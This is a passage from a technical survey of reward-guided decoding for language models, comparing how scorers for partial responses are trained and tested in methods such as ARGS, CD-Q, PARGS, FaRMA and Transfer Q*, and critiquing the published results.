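The choice of prompts may matter more than either. HH-RLHF has two replies per prompt, so a correlation across the dataset mostly compares replies to different prompts. Some prompts lead to higher rewards than others whatever the reply, and a reward model can detect this from the prompt alone. Suppose half the prompts have an average reward of 6 and the other half 2, for prefixes and full replies alike. Within each prompt, prefix and final rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated. The correlation over all replies is then 0.8, although the prefix reward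 is useless for choosing between two replies to the same prompt. A decoder only chooses between replies to the same prompt, and Qiu and colleagues measured that kind of choice.

This objection doesn't apply to the accuracy result in CARDS, which compares two replies to the same prompt. It also doesn't show that the correlation within a prompt is always near zero. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) computed the correlation separately for each of 100 AlpacaFarm prompts, using responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model based on Mistral-7B. Partial and final rewards were positively correlated, both in their values and in their rank order. Qiu and colleagues used a single prompt, which is weak evidence for a general claim. Their stronger evidence is a decoding test on 100 AlpacaFarm prompts, repeated with three random seeds, in which an ordinary reward model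 pruned partial responses in a search tree. GPT-4 preferred the result to best-of-N with the same computing budget only 50.5% to 53% of the time.

### How a poor scorer can still help

Some errors in prefix scores cancel. At each step, ARGS compares candidates with the same prefix and the same number of tokens, so a general rise in reward with length affects them equally. The end-of-sequence token is an exception because it competes with tokens that continue the text.

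Even a weak correlation between prefix scores and final rewards can help with selection. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, picking the best of ten prefixes by score raises the expected final reward by 1.54ρ standard deviations. A scorer that orders 60% of pairs correctly has a correlation of about 0.31 and gains 0.48 standard deviations. At 52%, the correlation is 0.06 and the gain is 0.10. The difference between near-chance and slightly better accuracy therefore matters a lot, and published results for half responses include both.

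The reward model may also do better at some choices than others. In one example from Khanov and colleagues, a user asks what materials to look for in a winter glove. The greedy reply is "I'm not sure I understand the question", followed by a request for more detail. The guided reply recommends leather gloves. A short evasive reply is nearly complete after a few words, so a reward model's training set of finished replies probably includes many like it, and the model can give it a low score early. The scores helped less once the guided reply was under way, and seven sentences in a row began with "They are also".

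Reward models of the kind usually trained on complete responses can still help researchers build better prefix scorers. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) uses a large one to check training pairs of unfinished texts, and discards any pair on which the reward model and a second criterion disagree.

### ARGS under other judges

The best test of whether ARGS improves replies is to score them with a model that didn't guide the decoding. Li and colleagues ran ARGS on HH-RLHF with two base models and scored the replies with the guiding reward model, the reward model built for the other base model, and GPT-4, which rated them from 1 to 10.

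| Base model | Judge | No guidance | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Guiding reward model | 5.80 | 7.85 |
| LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B reward model | 1.58 | 2.94 |
| LLaMA-7B | GPT-4 | 5.26 | 5.82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Guiding reward model | 5.05 | 8.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | LLaMA-7B reward model | 6.05 | 2.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-4 | 7.05 | 7.57 |

For LLaMA-7B, all three judges favoured ARGS. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the guiding reward rose by 3.80 while the other reward model's score fell by 4.00. Li and colleagues say that scores from different reward models may not be informative because their preferences differ slightly. But on the Bradley-Terry scale, a drop of 4.00 means odds of about 55 to 1 against the guided reply, which is more than a slight difference. GPT-4 still gave the guided replies half a point more, and Claude 3 scored the two almost equally, at 7.89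 without guidance and 7.92 with it.

Khanov and colleagues ran a milder version of this test. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, they guided OPT models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters with reward models of 125 and 350 million parameters, and scored all the replies with the larger reward model. ARGS beat greedy decoding even when the smaller reward model guided it, though both reward models were trained on the same preference data.

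Rashid and colleagues compared ARGS with top-k sampling on three tasks, with 100 samples each. For summaries by GPT-2 Large, the average reward was −0.11 with top-k sampling and 1.57 with ARGS, a gain of several standard errors. The gains were less than two standard errors for dialogue with Llama-2-7B (−1.42 to −0.97) and for UltraFeedback prompts with Zephyr-7B (−0.18 to 0.01). Rashid and colleagues scored the responses with a complete-response reward model separate from the one that guided their own method, but it may have been the one that guided ARGS. They also ran ARGS greedily, and greedy decoding alone scored higher than top-k sampling in Khanov and colleagues' results, so guidance may not account for the whole gain.

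A test on English-to-German translation with Gemma-2B avoided both problems. It compared ARGS with greedy decoding using BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. ARGS scored 29.4 and greedy decoding 31.7, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 3.5 on each score.

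## How is a scorer for unfinished text trained?

In the translation test with Gemma-2B, Rashid and colleagues also tried a reward model trained on unfinished translations. Greedy decoding guided by this model reached a BLEU score of 33.2, higher than both ARGS and greedy decoding alone. The scores are too uncertain to settle the ranking, but the order is what one would expect if a scorer works best on the kind of text it was trained on.

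Cutting a finished response after any token gives a prefix to train on. Each prefix needs a label, but people usually rate only finished responses. Training methods differ mainly in where the label comes from, and the label determines what the scorer learns to estimate.

### Giving every prefix the final reward

The simplest label is the reward that the finished response earned. Mudgal and colleagues sample a response from the base model, score it with a complete-response reward model, and attach that one number to every prefix of the response. They call this CD-FUDGE, after Yang and Klein's classifier. For a response y of T tokens, with s_t standing for the prompt and the first t tokens, the loss is

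loss = ½ Σ_t ( V(s_t) − r(x, y) )².

Suppose the base model answers the carpet question with "First, scrub with hot water" and gets a reward of −2. The prefix "First, scrub" then gets the label −2. Another sample with the same beginning may get a reward of +2. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label, so over many samples the score of "First, scrub" settles at −1, its value under the base model.

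Mudgal and colleagues prove that, on average, the gradient of this loss equals the gradient from training against the true value. They also prove that training converges, but only under conditions on the loss that neural networks need not meet. Both results require responses sampled from the base model.

Deng and Raffel used text that people had written. For toxicity, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million online comments, each with a human rating between 0 and 1. For sentiment, they used millions of product and film reviews. Their loss also compares every prefix with the final label, but it gives later prefixes more weight:

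loss = Σ_t t · ( V(s_t) − label )² / (1 + 2 + … + T).

In a 20-token comment, the last ten prefixes carry 74% of the weight. Dividing by 1 + 2 + … + T also gives a five-token prefix a weight of 5/55 in a ten-token comment but 5/210 in a 20-token one, so the estimate for that prefix leans toward how short comments end.

Deng and Raffel's scorer therefore estimates how a text will turn out if an internet commenter finishes it, while CD-FUDGE estimates how it will turn out if the base model does. Training their scorer requires no samples from the base model, so they could use the same one with both GPT-2 and LLaMA.

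### Learning from the prediction one token later

A single final reward is a noisy label for unfinished text. For "First, scrub", the labels have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.7. If two candidate tokens had values 0.1 apart and rewards this variable, it would take about 2,400 endings per token to make the gap twice its standard error. Training data almost never contains the same long prefix twice, so the scorer has to average over similar prefixes.

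CD-Q, the other method from Mudgal and colleagues, replaces most of those noisy labels with the scorer's own predictions. It trains the scorer to satisfy the recursion for ordinary values:

- if s_t is unfinished, target = Σ p(v | s_t) · V(s_t + v), summed over the vocabulary;
- if s_t is finished, target = r(x, y);
- loss = ½ Σ_t ( V(s_t) − target )².

Using a later prediction as the training target for an earlier one is called bootstrapping. During each update, training treats the target as a fixed number. Otherwise it could reduce the loss by moving the later prediction toward the earlier one, even though the later one is based on more information. DQN, the algorithm that learned to play Atari games, also treats its target as fixed during each update.

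The bootstrapped label doesn't depend on which token happened to come next, because it averages over all possible next tokens. The average is weighted by the base model's probabilities, so the training text can come from any source. But the base model has to run during training, and the scorer must produce values for all possible next tokens at once to keep the computation manageable.

The weakness of bootstrapping is that the predictions it learns from are arbitrary early in training. The true reward appears only at the last token and moves backward from there. If the scorer kept a separate number for each prefix, a 128-token response would need 128 rounds of updates before the reward reached the first token. A neural network shares its weights across prefixes, so both information and mistakes spread faster. If the scorer wrongly gives "First, scrub with hot water" a value of +1, that mistake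 will raise the value of "First, scrub" as well.

Choosing between final rewards and bootstrapped labels is a trade-off between variance and bias. Final rewards are right on average but vary widely, and more data reduces the effect of that variation. Bootstrapped labels vary less, but they may all be wrong in the same direction, and more data doesn't fix that until the scorer's predictions for later tokens improve.

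*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* mixes the two with an algorithm called TD(λ). Since λ already stands for guidance strength here, let m be the mixing weight:

label(s_t) = (1 − m) · V(s_{t+1}) + m · label(s_{t+1}).

With m = 1, the label for every prefix is the final reward, and with m = 0 it is the next prediction. Most of the experiments used m = 0.95. At that setting, the final reward makes up about half of the label at 14 tokens before the end and about 5% at 60 tokens before the end. In the middle of a long answer, the label is therefore mostly a blend of predictions from the next few dozen tokens.

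In that paper, the mixture did slightly better than m = 0 on a summarization task. On helpful and harmless dialogue with LLaMA-2 7B, it reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than m = 1, which the paper calls Online FUDGE. Mudgal and colleagues also found that final-reward labels were noisier. With response length as the reward, CD-FUDGE's predictions for complete replies scattered much more around the true lengths than CD-Q's did. The researchers suspect this noise is why CD-FUDGE did worse at choosing among blocks of text.

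However, *Value Augmented Sampling* found that a label using only the token that actually came next worked much better than CD-Q's exact average over the vocabulary, for a scorer with one output for each of LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens. The paper's explanation is that rare tokens hardly occur in the training data, so the scorer's outputs for them are close to arbitrary, and the exact average includes those outputs in the label.

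### Letting prefixes inherit the winner's label

The methods so far need a rating or a reward for each response. PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), from Rashid and colleagues, trains directly on preference pairs. It cuts both responses of a pair after i tokens and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to what remains:

loss_i = −log σ( V(first i tokens of y₊) − V(first i tokens of y₋) ).

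This labeling assumes that if one response is preferred to another, its beginning is also preferred. That will often be false for a single pair. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people find partial responses hard to compare, and they defend the label as recording which beginning led to the preferred response.

They show in Lemma 2 that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible scorer, σ(V(a) − V(b)) equals the probability that a response beginning with a beats one beginning with b in the preference data. In the earlier A/B example, A always leads to a reward of 1, and B leads to 2 or 0 with equal probability. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, B beats A half the time, so PARGS would give the two prefixes the same score. The decoder would then pick B half the time, as in controlled decoding.

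The lemma can't hold exactly in general, however flexible the scorer. In the carpet example, "scrub" earns −2 three times out of four and +2 otherwise, "blot" always earns 1 and "call" always earns 0. A response beginning with "scrub" beats one beginning with "call" 31% of the time, which requires a score gap of −0.80. "Call" beats "blot" 27% of the time, which requires a gap of −1. The gap between "scrub" and "blot" would then be −1.80, which gives "scrub" a 14% chance of winning, but its actual chance is 22%. No three scores can match all three win rates, so the trained scorer only approximates them, though it still ranks the three words in the right order.

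Theorem 3 is the source of the ratio of two KL-regularized optima mentioned earlier, and its derivation is short. Dividing the decoder's p(v | s) · exp(λV(s + v)) by exp(λV(s)), which is the same for every candidate, and writing p(v | s) as p(s + v) / p(s) gives

p(s + v) · exp( λV(s + v) ) / [ p(s) · exp( λV(s) ) ].

Apart from constants, the numerator and the denominator are the two optima, which the theorem calls RLHF policies. The derivation doesn't depend on how V was obtained, so it also applies to ARGS or to a scorer with random weights. Evidence that PARGS has better scores has to come from experiments.

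Because a pair of 100-token responses contains 100 pairs of prefixes, Rashid and colleagues trained on a random subset of these pairs. They varied the subset's size on Reddit summaries, using GPT-2 Large as the base model, and scored the outputs with a separate reward model. The average reward was 1.64 when the subset had as many prefix pairs as the dataset had complete pairs, 2.32 with 1.5 times as many, 2.36 with twice as many and 2.23 with three times as many. The standard errors are about 0.2, so the last three averages are indistinguishable, while training time doubled from 1.5 to 3 hours on four GPUs.

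ARGS scored 1.57 on the same task, so training on the smallest subset barely helped. With twice as many prefix pairs and the greedy selection used in ARGS, PARGS scored 2.06. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B, PARGS scored −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, with standard errors of about 0.2, so training on prefixes gave no measurable gain there.

### Scoring a prefix by its best possible ending

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that both PARGS and controlled decoding can prefer the wrong prefix. Their argument against PARGS uses three comparisons. Suppose the best answer to the carpet question and two poor answers all begin "First, blot", while a middling answer begins "First, call". The middling answer loses to the best answer and beats both poor ones. The "blot" answers win only one comparison in three, so PARGS scores "blot" below "call", although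 only "blot" leads to the best answer.

The controlled decoding paper gives the example of a prefix that the base model finishes with a reward of 6 half the time and −6 otherwise. Its value is the average, 0. Another prefix always leads to a reward of 4, so controlled decoding prefers that one.

Their remedy is to give each prefix the reward of the best response that could follow it. Searching all responses is impossible, so they impose a condition on neighbouring scores:

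V(s) = max over v of V(s + v).

FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment) uses CD-Q's recursion with a maximum in place of the average. Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of complete responses and a second loss on prefixes of preferred responses, which needs no preference labels. The second loss is ½( V(s) − max V(s + v) )², where V(s) is the score of prefix s and the maximum is over next tokens v. This maximum requires a score for every next token, which FaRMA produces in one pass. With unlimited training and a flexible enough model, provably no prefix scores higher than one that can still lead to the best response.

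In the A/B example, the best ending after B earns 2, so B scores 2 and A scores 1. At λ = 1 the decoder picks B with probability e² / (e² + e), or 73%. The gap from the other two targets depends on the guidance strength:

| Score used for the first token | Chance of B at λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model average (controlled decoding) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Soft value (response-level optimum) | 50.1% | 61% | 91% |
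| Best ending | 52.5% | 73% | 95% |

At λ = 1 the best-ending score overshoots by about as much as the average undershoots. Its reward minus KL is 1.206, slightly below controlled decoding's 1.217. At λ = 3 its KL divergence from the optimum is 0.01 nats, compared with 0.56 for the average.

The counterexample to controlled decoding also depends on λ. At λ = 1, the gamble between 6 and −6 has a soft value of 5.31, so the response-level optimum favors the gamble over a certain 4, as FaRMA does. At λ = 0.1, the soft value is 1.70 and the certain 4 is better, with the switch at about λ = 0.34. Choosing the certain 4 is a mistake only if the decoder can steer strongly enough to reach the 6.

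The paper argues more broadly that a value function shouldn't depend on the base model, because the base model is the thing we want to improve. That reasoning suits retraining better than decoding. In decoding, a frozen base model still writes the rest of the answer, so the likelihood of each ending matters. If the base model in the A/B example writes the good ending after B only once in a million times and otherwise earns 0, the best-ending score of B is still 2, and the decoder still picks B 73% of the time. At λ = 1, guidance raises the chance of the good ending after B to only about seven in a million, so the expected reward is 0.27, compared with 0.50 without guidance.

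Taking a maximum over learned scores also tends to overestimate the value, because the largest score is often the one with the largest error. If 32,000 tokens had equal true values and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the maximum would be about 0.4 too high on average. The rare tokens that caused problems for the exact average in *Value Augmented Sampling* could cause larger ones here, because the maximum ignores how unlikely they are. That paper also tested ILQL, an earlier method that estimates values for a policy trained to maximize reward with no KL penalty. An online version of ILQL did worse than the values estimated under the base model, although the two scorers also had different output layers.

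FaRMA's own results are good. A separate complete-response reward model scored the replies:

| Scorer | Reddit summaries, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 1.80 |

The standard errors, based on 100 summaries and 50 dialogues, are between 0.12 and 0.19. FaRMA leads PARGS by about two standard errors on summaries and less than one on dialogue. FaRMA's scorer also has a different output layer from the others, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the best-ending target. The table also doesn't show that base-model averages make poor targets, since *Value Augmented Sampling* got strong results from them with a different training procedure.

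### Adding consistency terms to an ordinary reward model

All of these methods except FaRMA produce a scorer that is separate from the complete-response reward model. Nikulkov, in April 2026, trained one model to do both jobs. Temporally coherent reward modeling keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and adds two penalties for each response in the pair:

- lookahead: Σ_t ( V(s_t) − V(full response) )², with weight 0.01;
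- smoothness: Σ_t ( V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) )², with weight 0.1.

Training treats the later score as a fixed number in both the lookahead term and the smoothness term. The lookahead term is CD-FUDGE's loss with the model's own final score as the label. The smoothness term is a bootstrapped loss that uses the actual next token. Nikulkov proves that exactly minimizing either term alone makes the score of a prefix equal to the expected final score. The expectation is over how responses in the training data continue, so the score approximates a base model's value function only if the base model writes similar text.

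Nikulkov trained on 90% of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public dataset of preference pairs, and tested on the rest. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred response higher, given half of each response and given the whole.

| Starting model | Ordinary reward model (half / whole) | ImplicitPRM (half / whole) | Temporally coherent (half / whole) |
|---|---|---|---|
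| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0 / 83.9 | 73.6 / 78.2 | 63.5 / 84.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3 / 86.5 | 75.3 / 79.8 | 57.6 / 86.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 / 90.3 | 77.8 / 83.0 | 74.3 / 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 / 92.6 | 79.8 / 84.4 | 84.7 / 92.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.1 / 93.5 | 78.3 / 82.6 | 88.9 / 93.6 |

On Qwen3-32B, half-response accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9% with no loss on whole responses. On the small models, ImplicitPRM was far more accurate at the halfway point. It fine-tunes a language model with DPO and scores a text by the log of the ratio between the fine-tuned model's probability for it and the original model's, which gives a score at every token. However, it loses 6 to 11 points of accuracy on whole responses. That loss might be acceptable for a decoder that scores only unfinished text, at least with a scorer of one or two billion parameters.

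The separate effects of the two terms fit the bias-variance account. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on half-responses was 61.1% with smoothness alone at its usual weight, 77.9% with lookahead alone, and 84.7% with both. Setting either weight too high lowered accuracy. With lookahead alone at a weight of 0.1, accuracy fell to 88.3% on whole responses and 66.8% on half-responses. A model that gave every text the same score would make both penalties zero, so too much weight on them conflicts with the Bradley-Terry loss.

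Nikulkov recommends treating the final score as fixed because, he writes, whole-response accuracy otherwise degrades faster. But in the reported results, accuracy at a lookahead weight of 0.1 was lower with the final score fixed (88.3%) than without (90.8%). Either the advice is wrong for this term or the labels on the two sets of results are swapped.

The scores are also only approximately expected values. If they were exact, the difference between the final score and the score halfway through would be uncorrelated with the halfway score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so prefixes with high scores tend to finish even higher, and the scores are too close together. If this shrinkage is uniform, it doesn't harm decoding because a larger λ cancels it. If it varies between prefixes, it would make guidance too weak in some places and too strong in others.

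### How accurate are the scorers?

Controlled decoding's scorers were much less accurate than their teacher. On 1,500 held-out pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the reward model picked the preferred response 70.9% of the time. Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorers on the same complete responses:

| Model | Accuracy on test pairs | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|
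| Reward model | 70.9% | 80.4% |
| CD-Q | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| CD-FUDGE | 62.9% | 63.2% |

Scoring a complete response is easier than scoring an unfinished one because the scorer's target is the reward model's output, so a perfect copy would also score 70.9%. The eight-point loss can't come from uncertainty about how a response will continue, since these responses were already complete. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data and describe good performance on this test as necessary but not sufficient. They trained the scorers on replies to Reddit conversations, so some of the loss may come from testing them on a different kind of text.

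The 88.9% on Qwen3-32B isn't directly comparable, since the Skywork pairs are much easier to judge. When Nikulkov trained and tested Llama 3.1 8B on the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the temporally coherent model scored 66.1% from half a response and 72.5% from the whole, compared with 53.3% and 72.2% for the ordinary reward model. The improvement at the halfway point is still large, but the two responses in a pair from this dataset are often hard to tell apart even when complete.

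Half-response accuracy also tests an easier task than guided decoding requires. It compares two texts that may differ in every sentence, while a tokenwise decoder compares candidates that differ only in their last token. Some of Nikulkov's other results come closer to that comparison. In one example, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The temporally coherent model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered afterward, while the ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout.

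Results were weaker on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which a model must find the first wrong step. A temporally coherent Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths solutions labelled right or wrong reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on faulty and correct solutions) of 44.9. Trained on the general Skywork data instead, it scored 23.7. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on step-level labels scored 73.5. Scorers trained on whole-response labels are evidently much worse at locating errors.

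The most direct way to check a scorer is to compare its prediction for a prefix with an estimate of the prefix's true value. *Value Augmented Sampling* estimates the true value by cutting responses in half, having the base model write ten endings for each, and averaging the rewards. As the number of training examples increased from 32,000 to 64,000 to 96,000, the scorer's mean squared error fell from 0.852 to 0.811 to 0.676, and the reward of the guided text rose from 0.287 to 0.355 to 0.411. Part of the remaining error comes from the test, because an average of ten endings is a noisy estimate of the true value.

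## Does the value estimate still hold once the text is being steered?

In the accuracy check from *Value Augmented Sampling*, the base model wrote both the first half of each response and the ten endings. Guidance changes both parts. A guided decoder picks tokens the base model would rarely pick, so the scorer must score prefixes unlike those it was trained on. The decoder also keeps steering after the token being scored, so the response tends to end better than the scorer predicts.

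Steering changes how a response ends, which is a problem for the ordinary value that controlled decoding uses but not for the soft value, which already accounts for later steering. *Q♯* (2025) differs from two earlier methods mainly in that it trains its scorer to estimate the soft value, while they guide with the base model's expected reward. It uses distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the spread of possible rewards as well as their average, and it keeps adding samples to its training data as the scorer improves. It provably converges to the response-level optimum if the scorer can represent the true soft value.

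Unfamiliar prefixes are a problem for every target. As a rough guide, if a guided decoder is K nats from the base model, it takes about e^K samples from the base model to get one response that looks typical of the decoder. That is about 150 samples at 5 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats. Liu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and gained little from a fifth. A scorer shares what it learns across prompts, so it may extrapolate well to text outside its training data, but this isn't guaranteed.

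### Small errors add up

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows that a small scoring error can badly distort the distribution of long responses. In one example, the base model picks a, b or c with equal probability at every step, and only responses without a c are correct. The ideal decoder never picks c and picks a and b equally often. If the scorer overestimates the chance of success by 10% whenever the latest token is a, the decoder picks a 52.4% of the time. The distribution of whole responses drifts from the ideal one in proportion to the square root of the length, until the two barely overlap. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the gap is 0.21 at 128 tokens, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000.

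In another example, the scorer gives each prefix the correct score for the prefix one token shorter. All the candidates for the next token then get the same score, so guidance has no effect, even though every estimate of the average exponentiated reward is within a factor of two of the true value.

Errors don't grow with the length of the text if the scores are consistent with one another, meaning that they are the exact values for some slightly different reward. The decoder then steers correctly for that reward instead of the intended one. Training a scorer on its own later predictions pushes it toward this kind of consistency, though only approximately.

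As a remedy, Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the decoder erase tokens. Their method, VGB, adds or removes tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the scorer and the base model. If it runs long enough and the scores of complete responses are right, it samples responses in the correct proportions even when the scores of unfinished text are wrong. They tested it on balanced brackets, Python test cases and similar tasks, not on a reward learned from human preferences.

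### Retraining the scorer on steered text

Liu and colleagues address both changes by training on text that the guided decoder wrote. Their method, iterative value refinement, has three steps:

1. The base model writes four responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A small language model learns to predict the final reward from every prefix, using the same squared-error loss as CD-FUDGE.
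3. The decoder uses this scorer at λ = 2 to write new responses, the reward model scores them, and the scorer trains again.

The last step can repeat, but they usually stop after two rounds of training.

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, a second round of training at λ = 1 raises the chance of B from 50% to 68%, and a third changes nothing because each response involves only two choices. With exact scores, each round corrects the values one choice further from the end, so a long response could need many rounds.

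The retrained scores also depend on the guidance strength used to generate the training data. A scorer trained on text generated at λ = 2 predicts how responses end at λ = 2, so its predictions are mismatched again at any other strength.

The tests used a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for Reddit summaries, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for HH-RLHF dialogue, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for general instructions. The table shows average rewards on the first two tasks when each scorer guided a beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

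| Scorer | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Iterative refinement, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Iterative refinement, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

In dialogue, the second round raised the reward by 0.3 and a third raised it by about 0.05. For summaries, the second round added 0.05, less than the 0.2 gap between FUDGE and the one-round version, which differs mainly in that it trains on four responses per prompt. If the reward model matches people's preferences, a gain of 0.3 means they would choose the new reply 57% of the time, and a gain of 0.05 means 51%. Dialogue may have gained more because its replies could be twice as long as summaries (128 tokens against 64), leaving more later steering that the first scorer didn't account for, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

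Stronger guidance widened the gap. When the scorers guided ordinary sampling on summaries, the rewards for ARGS, FUDGE and Value Augmented Sampling fell once the KL divergence passed 0.4. At a divergence of 0.8, the refined scorer's reward was about 3.5, while the others' were below 3.2. A mismatch would produce this pattern, but the refined scorer also learned from more responses, which could explain it too, and there is no such curve for the one-round version to help separate the two explanations.

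GPT-4 preferred the refined scorer's dialogue replies to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling. This comparison also leaves out the one-round version. Liu and colleagues estimate that their method takes eight times as much training computation as either FUDGE or Value Augmented Sampling.

### Borrowing endings from an aligned model

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, estimate the value without training a scorer. They want the reward that a well-aligned model would earn from a prefix, and developers have already published many models fine-tuned toward common rewards. The direct version of their method, Transfer Q*, needs a model aligned to the target reward. At each step, the decoder does the following:

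1. It takes the aligned model's ten most likely next tokens.
2. The aligned model writes a complete ending after each one, and the reward model scores the result.
3. It multiplies each token's probability under the aligned model by exp(λ × score), with λ = 1, and rescales.

The aligned model supplies the candidates, their probabilities and the endings. The rule is therefore the same as in controlled decoding, except that the base is an aligned model and a sampled ending replaces the trained scorer. The endings are sampled without the decoder's extra steering, so the mismatch is smaller but doesn't disappear.

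The A/B example shows how small the gap between Transfer Q* and the response-level optimum can be. Suppose the aligned model has reached the response-level optimum at λ = 1, so it picks B 61% of the time and then the good ending 88% of the time. With exact averages, Transfer Q* raises these to 77% and 98%. Its expected reward is then 1.740 at a KL divergence of 0.614 nats from the original base model, almost exactly the same as the response-level optimum at that divergence. Controlled decoding on the original base model can't exceed 1.5 at any strength.

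The indirect version is for cases where the available model is aligned to a different reward, r′, and the target is r. Dividing the response-level optimum for r by the one for r′ removes the base model:

q_r(y | x) ∝ q_r′(y | x) · exp( λ [ r(x, y) − r′(x, y) ] ).

The decoder can therefore draw an ending from the available model and multiply the ending's reward by a weight w, the ratio of its probabilities under the two optima. Endings that score higher under r than under r′ get more weight. This technique is called importance sampling.

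The weights average 1 over many endings, which makes the estimate correct, but the algorithm draws only one ending per candidate. Suppose one candidate's ending has a reward of −2 and a weight of 3, and another's has a reward of −3 and a weight of 1. The weighted scores are −6 and −3, so the decoder favours the candidate with the worse ending. Adding ten to every reward should make no difference, but it would change the scores to 24 and 7 and reverse the order.

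Chakraborty and colleagues tested the direct version on six combinations of dataset, language model and reward model, including one that used UltraFeedback prompts and Zephyr-7B-α, a DPO-tuned version of Mistral-7B. It earned the highest average reward in all six. On three of them, GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good as controlled decoding's on 65% to 67% of 300 prompts. These results don't show how much the better value estimate contributed. The code for controlled decoding was unavailable, so the baseline was an approximation without a trained scorer. They also describe controlled decoding as steering the model from before DPO training, so Transfer Q* started from a better model.

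To test the indirect version, they made the final layers of reward models sparse, which left no model aligned to the new reward. The indirect version earned more reward than the direct one, which ignored the change. It also earned the highest average reward in two tests with real pairs of rewards. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reuses the sampled endings to maximize one reward while keeping others above set thresholds.

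The theoretical guarantee covers the direct version with exact averages. Under this guarantee, the reward falls short of the highest possible by at most 1/λ times the KL divergence between the reward-maximizing distribution and the base model, minus a term for the extra steering. Here λ is the strength used to train the aligned model. If the base model would write the best response one time in a million, the KL term is 13.8 at λ = 1, before the steering term is subtracted. That is much larger than the reward gains in most of these experiments.

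### Scorers that worked on other models

Some scorers have worked well on models they weren't trained for. In their fifth experiment, Mudgal and colleagues took CD-Q scorers trained for PaLM 2-XXS and used them unchanged to steer two larger models, PaLM 2-S toward longer replies and PaLM 2-XS toward helpfulness and harmlessness. Both times, the scorer did about as well as best-of-N at the same KL divergence. The helpfulness and harmlessness scorer had done worse than best-of-N on PaLM 2-XXS, so the change of model doesn't seem to have hurt it.

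They also used the scorer on a DPO-tuned model it had not been trained on, choosing among 8 sampled blocks of text at a time. At about 5 nats, about half of which came from DPO, the win rate was similar to the untuned model's with 32 blocks. Choosing the best block depends only on the order of the scores, so an error that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change the choice.

Liu and colleagues found something similar with a scorer trained on responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It raised the average reward by 11.8 on that model, 11.5 on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 12.8 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also trained one scorer on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on responses from an "uncensored" version of it, then tried both scorers on both models. The table shows how often the classifier LlamaGuard-2 classified the replies to 200 jailbreak prompts as safe.

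| Model being steered | No guidance | Scorer from the aligned model | Scorer from the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Llama-3 | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored Llama-3 | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The scorer from the uncensored model did better on both models, including the aligned one, which it didn't match. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because an uncensored model produces more varied responses for the scorer to learn from. With 200 prompts, the 1.4-point difference on the aligned model amounts to about three replies, so it shows only that the mismatched scorer was no worse.

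Nikulkov tested temporally coherent reward models on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. On Skywork pairs, a model trained on Skywork picked the preferred response 84.6% of the time when given half of each response and 92.1% when given the whole. A model trained on HH-RLHF scored 66.5% and 73.4%, which is 18 to 19 points lower in both cases. In five of the six combinations of different training and test data, half-response accuracy fell by fewer points than whole-response accuracy, but in five of the six it also lost a larger share of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing. Scores for unfinished text therefore seem to transfer about as well as scores for finished text. But these datasets differ in what people preferred as well as in who wrote the responses, and none of the text came from a guided decoder.

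Nikulkov also tested a frozen, temporally coherent value model on text from a changing model, by using it in PPO training as the language model moved away from its starting point. The resulting language model earned rewards comparable to those from the usual setup. However, the PPO settings used the value model only as a baseline to subtract from the final reward. Errors in that baseline make training noisier without changing its average direction, whereas errors in a guided decoder's scores can change which token it picks.

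### How far the text has moved

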